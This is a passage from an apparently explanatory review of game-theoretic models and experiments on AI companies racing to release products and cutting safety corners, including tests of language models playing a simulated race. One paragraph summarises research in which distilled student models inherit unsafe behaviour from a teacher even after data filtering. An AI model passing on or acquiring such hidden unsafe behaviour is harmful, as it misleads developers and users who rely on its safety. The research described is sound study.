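Since liability can't solve the whole problem, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between products. Governments could support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and give academic researchers more access to data and computing power. Choi and colleagues expect these tools to have limited effect, especially because fear of missing out leads firms to race under a much wider range of conditions. They therefore see a case for direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

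Open-weight models make it easier for latecomers to compete, but if many companies build on the same model, their products will share its faults. A company also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The liability formula applies to harm that the firms can cause without suffering it themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a disaster hurts both competitors equally, whoever causes it. A firm then faces the same cost whether it leads or follows, so the cost doesn't affect its decision about when to release. Tan finds that liability would have to reach twice what the disaster costs each firm to prevent releases that are expected to lose money. The race is a winner-takes-all contest to build human-level AI, so this figure is a poor guide for ordinary products. But the model shows that sharing a danger doesn't necessarily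 restrain companies.

### What copying does to the race

Choi and colleagues' formula for the gain from going first suggests that copying features has two opposite effects on the race, although they don't model copying. If rivals can copy a feature quickly, the early firm keeps less of the market, so *k* falls and the race weakens. But if the copies have the same faults as the original, *ρ* rises and the race strengthens.

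The second effect concerns competition in period 2. A firm whose product is safe would have the market to itself if its rival's product were unsafe. The more alike the products are, the less likely it is that only one is safe, so the firm expects to face competition and has more reason to secure an early lead.

The table shows *E*<sub>p</sub> for a perfect test, with *λ* = 0.2, *L* = 5 and *δ* = 1 as before. The thresholds are still 0.1 and 0.2.

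| | Slow copying (*k* = 0.8) | Quick copying (*k* = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks (*ρ* = 0) | 0.192: both wait or both rush | 0.096: both wait |
| Identical risks (*ρ* = 1) | 0.240: both rush | 0.120: both wait or both rush |

When copying is slow and the risks are unrelated, there are two equilibria, and trust could prevent a race. If the risks are identical instead, trust can't prevent it. Quick copying ends the race if the risks are unrelated. When copying is quick and also makes the risks identical, the two effects roughly cancel out, and there are two equilibria again.

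The effect of similarity depends on how risky the products are. Moving from unrelated to identical risks multiplies *E*<sub>p</sub> by 1/(1 − *λ*), which adds 25% at a 20% risk and about 5% at a 5% risk. For most consumer features, the speed of copying should therefore matter more than similarity. Similarity can also slow firms down if tests are poor, because a rival's release gives them more information.

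Quick copying reduces the pressure to race only if executives expect it. An executive who believes that *k* is 0.9 will hurry even if it is really 0.6. Zuckerberg, for example, reportedly worried about missing the next shift even though Instagram had succeeded with its late copy of Snapchat's Stories.

### How large the early lead is

The chatbot market shows how hard *k* is to estimate. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) cites a Similarweb figure of 56.4% for October. ChatGPT's app share also fell, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to data from the research firm Apptopia cited by Fortune (2026). TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives 46.4% for the global AI assistant market.

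But ChatGPT looks much stronger when measured by sessions. The research firm Graphite estimated that it had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). People may visit several chatbots but do most of their work in one.

Because the model has only two firms, it is closer to a comparison of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini alone. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of their combined visits fell from about 89% to 66% in a year. In the first example, both firms rush when *k* is 0.89, and there are two equilibria when it is 0.66. These shares also reflect the quality of the products and Google's ability to promote Gemini through Search and Android, so they don't isolate the benefit of being early. But they suggest that a rival with good distribution can regain much of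 the share it lost.

### How alike the risks are

Nobody has measured *ρ* directly for AI products, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked their wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

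Other tests had similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models and found that models with more similarly structured responses shared more wrong answers. Groups of five models that Tieman and Markou selected for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

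These numbers shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because a wrong exam answer isn't a safety failure. They also don't show that companies copied each other. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which could give them the same weaknesses without any imitation.

One form of copying, distillation, does pass on faults directly. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that students pick up the teacher's errors disproportionately. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students picked up unsafe behaviour even after researchers filtered the training data. The behaviour increased by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and, in another, by 20 points more than in a control group, though results varied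 widely between training runs.

A company that distils a rival's model may copy weaknesses that neither company knows about. Copying only the idea of a feature avoids this problem. When Instagram copied Stories from Snapchat, for example, it used its own software and moderators.

### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, every unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released, and everyone learns of the accident by the end of that period. This fits some cases fairly well, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which users noticed quickly. But a chatbot that makes a teenager more isolated may do harm for months before anyone connects the harm to the chatbot.

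The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose victims in the first example could prove the cause of their injuries only 60% of the time. The firm's expected liability would fall from 5 to 3, and its expected profit in period 1 would rise from −0.2 to 0.2. It would then release immediately with or without a rival, though an outside observer might attribute the release to fear of missing out.

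Delayed harm also makes free-riding more dangerous. A firm that sees no accident after its rival's launch may conclude that its own similar product is safe, when the harm hasn't come to light yet.

The assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe product matters just as much. In the first example, a firm with no rival earns 0.6 on average by releasing early, because it can stop after an accident. If it couldn't stop and had to pay the same liability again in period 2, it would lose 0.4 on average. Firms would then have a stronger reason to test first, as long as they had to pay for the continuing harm.

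OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering model, and Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play, though that upset many users. Changing a product cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a suicide, or take back what attackers have learned from a powerful model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. If the firms pause, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

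The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, as with *k* = 0.7 in Choi and colleagues' model. Tan, by contrast, finds that a larger shared disaster doesn't deter racing. The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe each other's progress and respond by speeding up or slowing down, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

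Choi and colleagues also treat safety as a choice of when to release. A firm can test for one period or not at all, but it can't hire more testers or design a safer product. They acknowledge this limit. If a firm could spend money to cut the risk in the first example from 20% to 15%, release in period 1 would become profitable and the firm would have no reason to delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* instead models how firms divide their efforts between speed and safety.

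This omission limits which real cases of corner-cutting the model can explain. A shortage of time doesn't explain why Meta loosened its chatbots' rules. Twitter could have launched Spaces on the same day with more moderators, or with fewer people allowed to host.

The model also keeps the size of the market fixed. When two firms release early, they divide the same customers, so the second release exposes nobody new to the danger. But a copy can reach people who never used the original, as Facebook Live did. For products like that, the model underestimates the harm from a second early release.

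## 2026: the number of firms, falling behind and unsafe choices

Choi and colleagues' model of early release has only two firms, but more than two companies compete for chatbot users. Extra competitors could make each company more willing to cut safeguards, or they could change very little if a single rival is enough to start a race. The results of models from 2025 and 2026 differ.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

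In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

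They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. A much simpler example than their model shows why. Suppose an industry has 180 engineers. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the industry's engineers who work on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the fraction of its own engineers who work on safety. Each firm's only goal is to win with a safe AGI.

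With two firms of 90 engineers, each puts 30 on speed and 60 on safety. Each firm's chance of a safe win is 1/2 × 2/3, or 33.3%. If one firm moved six engineers from safety to speed, it would win more often but less safely, and its chance of a safe win would fall to 32.7%. With the same engineers split among three firms of 60, each starting with 20 on speed and 40 on safety, a firm's chance of a safe win is 22.2%. If one firm moves four engineers from safety to speed, its chance rises to 22.5%. All three firms therefore cut safety until none can gain by cutting more.

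| Firms | Engineers in each firm | Working on speed | Chance that the winner's AGI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 5 | 36 | 16 | 44% |

A firm that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Racing for something that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though the risk is so high that achieving it has negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit.

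Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 55%. A firm certain to win would expect 45 − 55, or −10, so nobody should want to build AGI. But if three equal firms are racing, each expects a third of 45, minus 55, which is −40. A firm that drops out can't win and still suffers if the others cause a catastrophe, so it expects −55 and does better by staying in the race.

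Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms keep racing in this situation "because other firms are racing". She and her co-authors think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and call for regulation while spending billions to develop it. The model shows that such behaviour can be consistent, but not what those executives believe. Tan finds a similar result in a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

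This reason to race is weaker for ordinary products. If a rival's chatbot harms a teenager, a company with no chatbot isn't directly harmed and doesn't pay damages. It might still suffer if the scandal led to strict rules for every AI company, but those rules would probably hurt it far less than a catastrophe that destroyed it.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because firms spend some of them on safety, but they make it more dangerous in a more crowded market. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Customers could lose from such a policy, though, because a dominant company may lose little when its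 product gets worse, as Google's search experiment in 2020 showed.

More firms don't make a race more dangerous in every model, so the number of firms alone isn't enough to judge how careful an industry will be. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, models a race in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make it less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra labs make each lab race harder if the total danger at a given research effort stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

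### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like those in Han's earlier models. The predictions they registered in advance failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race either.

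The experiment put people in pairs online and asked each to run a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice:

- Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending.
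- The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. In a tie, each got 50.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, had a 40% chance of a setback. A loser faced no such risk. The rules give these average payoffs for players who never change their choice in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

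| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, constant unsafe play looks like a bad idea unless the rival does it too. But players could also choose Unsafe just once, which was enough to win by half a step against a rival who always played safe. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice brought only a 10% chance of a setback and raised the average payoff from 59 to about 99. This may be one reason the maximum risk made so little difference.

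From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The 10% version differed significantly from the others in simple comparisons, but not after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

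### Copying a rival's choice and falling behind

The more interesting results are exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did.

Among players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. These figures use a log-odds coefficient of 0.61. The estimates were between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on whether the regression included the player's first choice.

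Some of this pattern may not be a response to the rival. If two cautious people are paired, both will often play safe and may appear to be copying each other. The regression that the researchers had registered in advance allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. With that adjustment, the coefficient fell to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

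The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. In pairs where both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind took more risks (coefficient −0.30 per step ahead, p = 0.048). This effect was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first choice (−0.24, p = 0.113).

After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated relationship was reversed. In a simpler regression that combined all these situations, players who were ahead seemed, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of earlier choices, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

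Even a perfect measurement of these patterns wouldn't show how much competition itself increases unsafe behaviour, because every player had one rival and the same prize for winning. Measuring that would require comparing these players with people who developed the technology alone, or varying the prize for finishing first. Hill and Stein varied competition, but only for imaginary projects.

The experiment also left out harm to others. An unsafe player risked only their own winnings, while a company that skips a safety test may hurt its users. People might be either more or less careful with someone else's safety than with £2 of their own.

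To model the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that successful strategies spread. Their model predicts that players will always play Unsafe when risk is low, but will start safe and then copy their rival when risk is high. According to later work by a group that includes both of them, the model at its main setting predicts 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe play at the three levels of risk. Real players were far less predictable, and the model fits their behaviour only when much more randomness is added. This is a reason to be cautious about the sharp thresholds in other models of races.

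### Races between language models

In a later paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' average rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human average was 56%. GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%, but its sequences of choices differed from people's.

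Two of the models also played against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five. In these games, the companies split a market worth 4 units per round, and each safe company pays 1 unit for safety.

| Companies | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Earnings per round if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.20 |

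Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the group grew. These figures can't isolate the effect of extra competitors, partly because the market stays the same size while each company's safety costs stay fixed. The last column, which follows from the rules, shows that five safe companies therefore lose money every round. The prompts also became longer with more players. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and no matching two-player games.

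The effect of falling behind also varied by model and prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% in last place. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the second pattern occurs because frequent unsafe play puts a company in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

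AI models may also not understand the game. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Changing which letter stood for Safe also affected its choices. Other models may understand the game better, but a low rate of unsafe play alone doesn't show that a model weighed the risks. These results are useful for studying AI agents, but they are weak evidence of how executives would behave.

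### When firms can hold back

The experiment's players couldn't talk to each other, but they could respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, such responses can be enough to sustain restraint. Its results depend on four quantities:

- *α*: how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits
- *β*: how quickly its rival's progress lowers them
- *g*: how fast safety research advances, compared with the firms' top speed
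- *λ*: the rate of disaster if the firms race, adjusted for how the danger grows during the race

"Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level with each other and with safety research can't sustain permanent pacing. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, both permanent pacing and always racing are possible.

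The first value is the extra growth in profits that both firms give up by pacing together. The second is larger because a firm that slows down alone gives up the benefit of its own progress while its rival keeps advancing. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety research instead moves at 90% of the firms' top speed, the values fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger, because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

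In an example with *λ* = 0.9, the future is worth 0.400 to each firm, relative to current profits, if both pace from the start and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it alone slows down until its rival catches up. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down if the other will race regardless.

The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks the arrangement. Secret development weakens this threat. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other numbers as above, pacing is worth 0.400. Secretly racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but about 0.410 if it takes one unit of time to notice. The arrangement fails once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units. If the danger is high enough, though, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

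In this model, a disaster threatens every firm's profits, but most harm from consumer products doesn't, so those products fall in the region where firms race.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

AI labs might move too fast even without a prize for being first, because each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates and prefers profits now to profits later. Gan tries to separate these reasons from the competition for commercial leadership.

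In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates software work on machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

Gan calculates how much of the difference in risk would disappear without the contest. The answer depends on whether the calculation first removes the contest or the labs' failure to bear the full danger, because the two reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to the gains from speed, including a better chance of winning. The contest explains an average of 65% of the difference across the two orders. The share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

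The calculation behind these percentages shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce the assumed race, but not how strong it really is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. Gan attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the shared danger can't explain. If the 18 months are shortened to less than about 13, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

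Safety rules and limits on speed also have different effects in Gan's model. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limits on the pace of development. In the model, such an accord can make development safer but doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from moving faster. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would reduce the risk only from 75% to about 54%.

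One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, since its competitors should slow down too. In both models, a lab that holds back can make its rivals safer, but only if they believe it will keep holding back.

### What copying features would change

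None of these models includes feature imitation, but it would affect three of the quantities that drive their results. One is the prize for being first. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to the danger at every lab, including its own, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Quick copying of features also reduces the reward for leading, but it does less to make a company bear the harm it causes. If OpenAI copies a feature from Meta, Meta doesn't have to pay for injuries caused by OpenAI's version.

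Copying also changes the size of a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader has less reason to wait for a distant follower, so copying could help by keeping the firms close together. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close competitors who know each other's capabilities are the most dangerous. The experiment's evidence on falling behind is too weak to settle which model is closer to how people behave.

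The third quantity is how much companies can see of each other's choices. Players in the experiment learned after every round whether their rival had been safe, but a company usually can't see which tests a competitor skipped, even when it can see that the competitor released a copy within weeks. If executives respond to unsafe choices as the players seemed to, they may cut their own tests because they wrongly assume that a fast rival has skipped some. Publishing test results could prevent that mistake. However, Tan finds that verifying rivals' research slows a race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one competitor may be about to take a clear lead.
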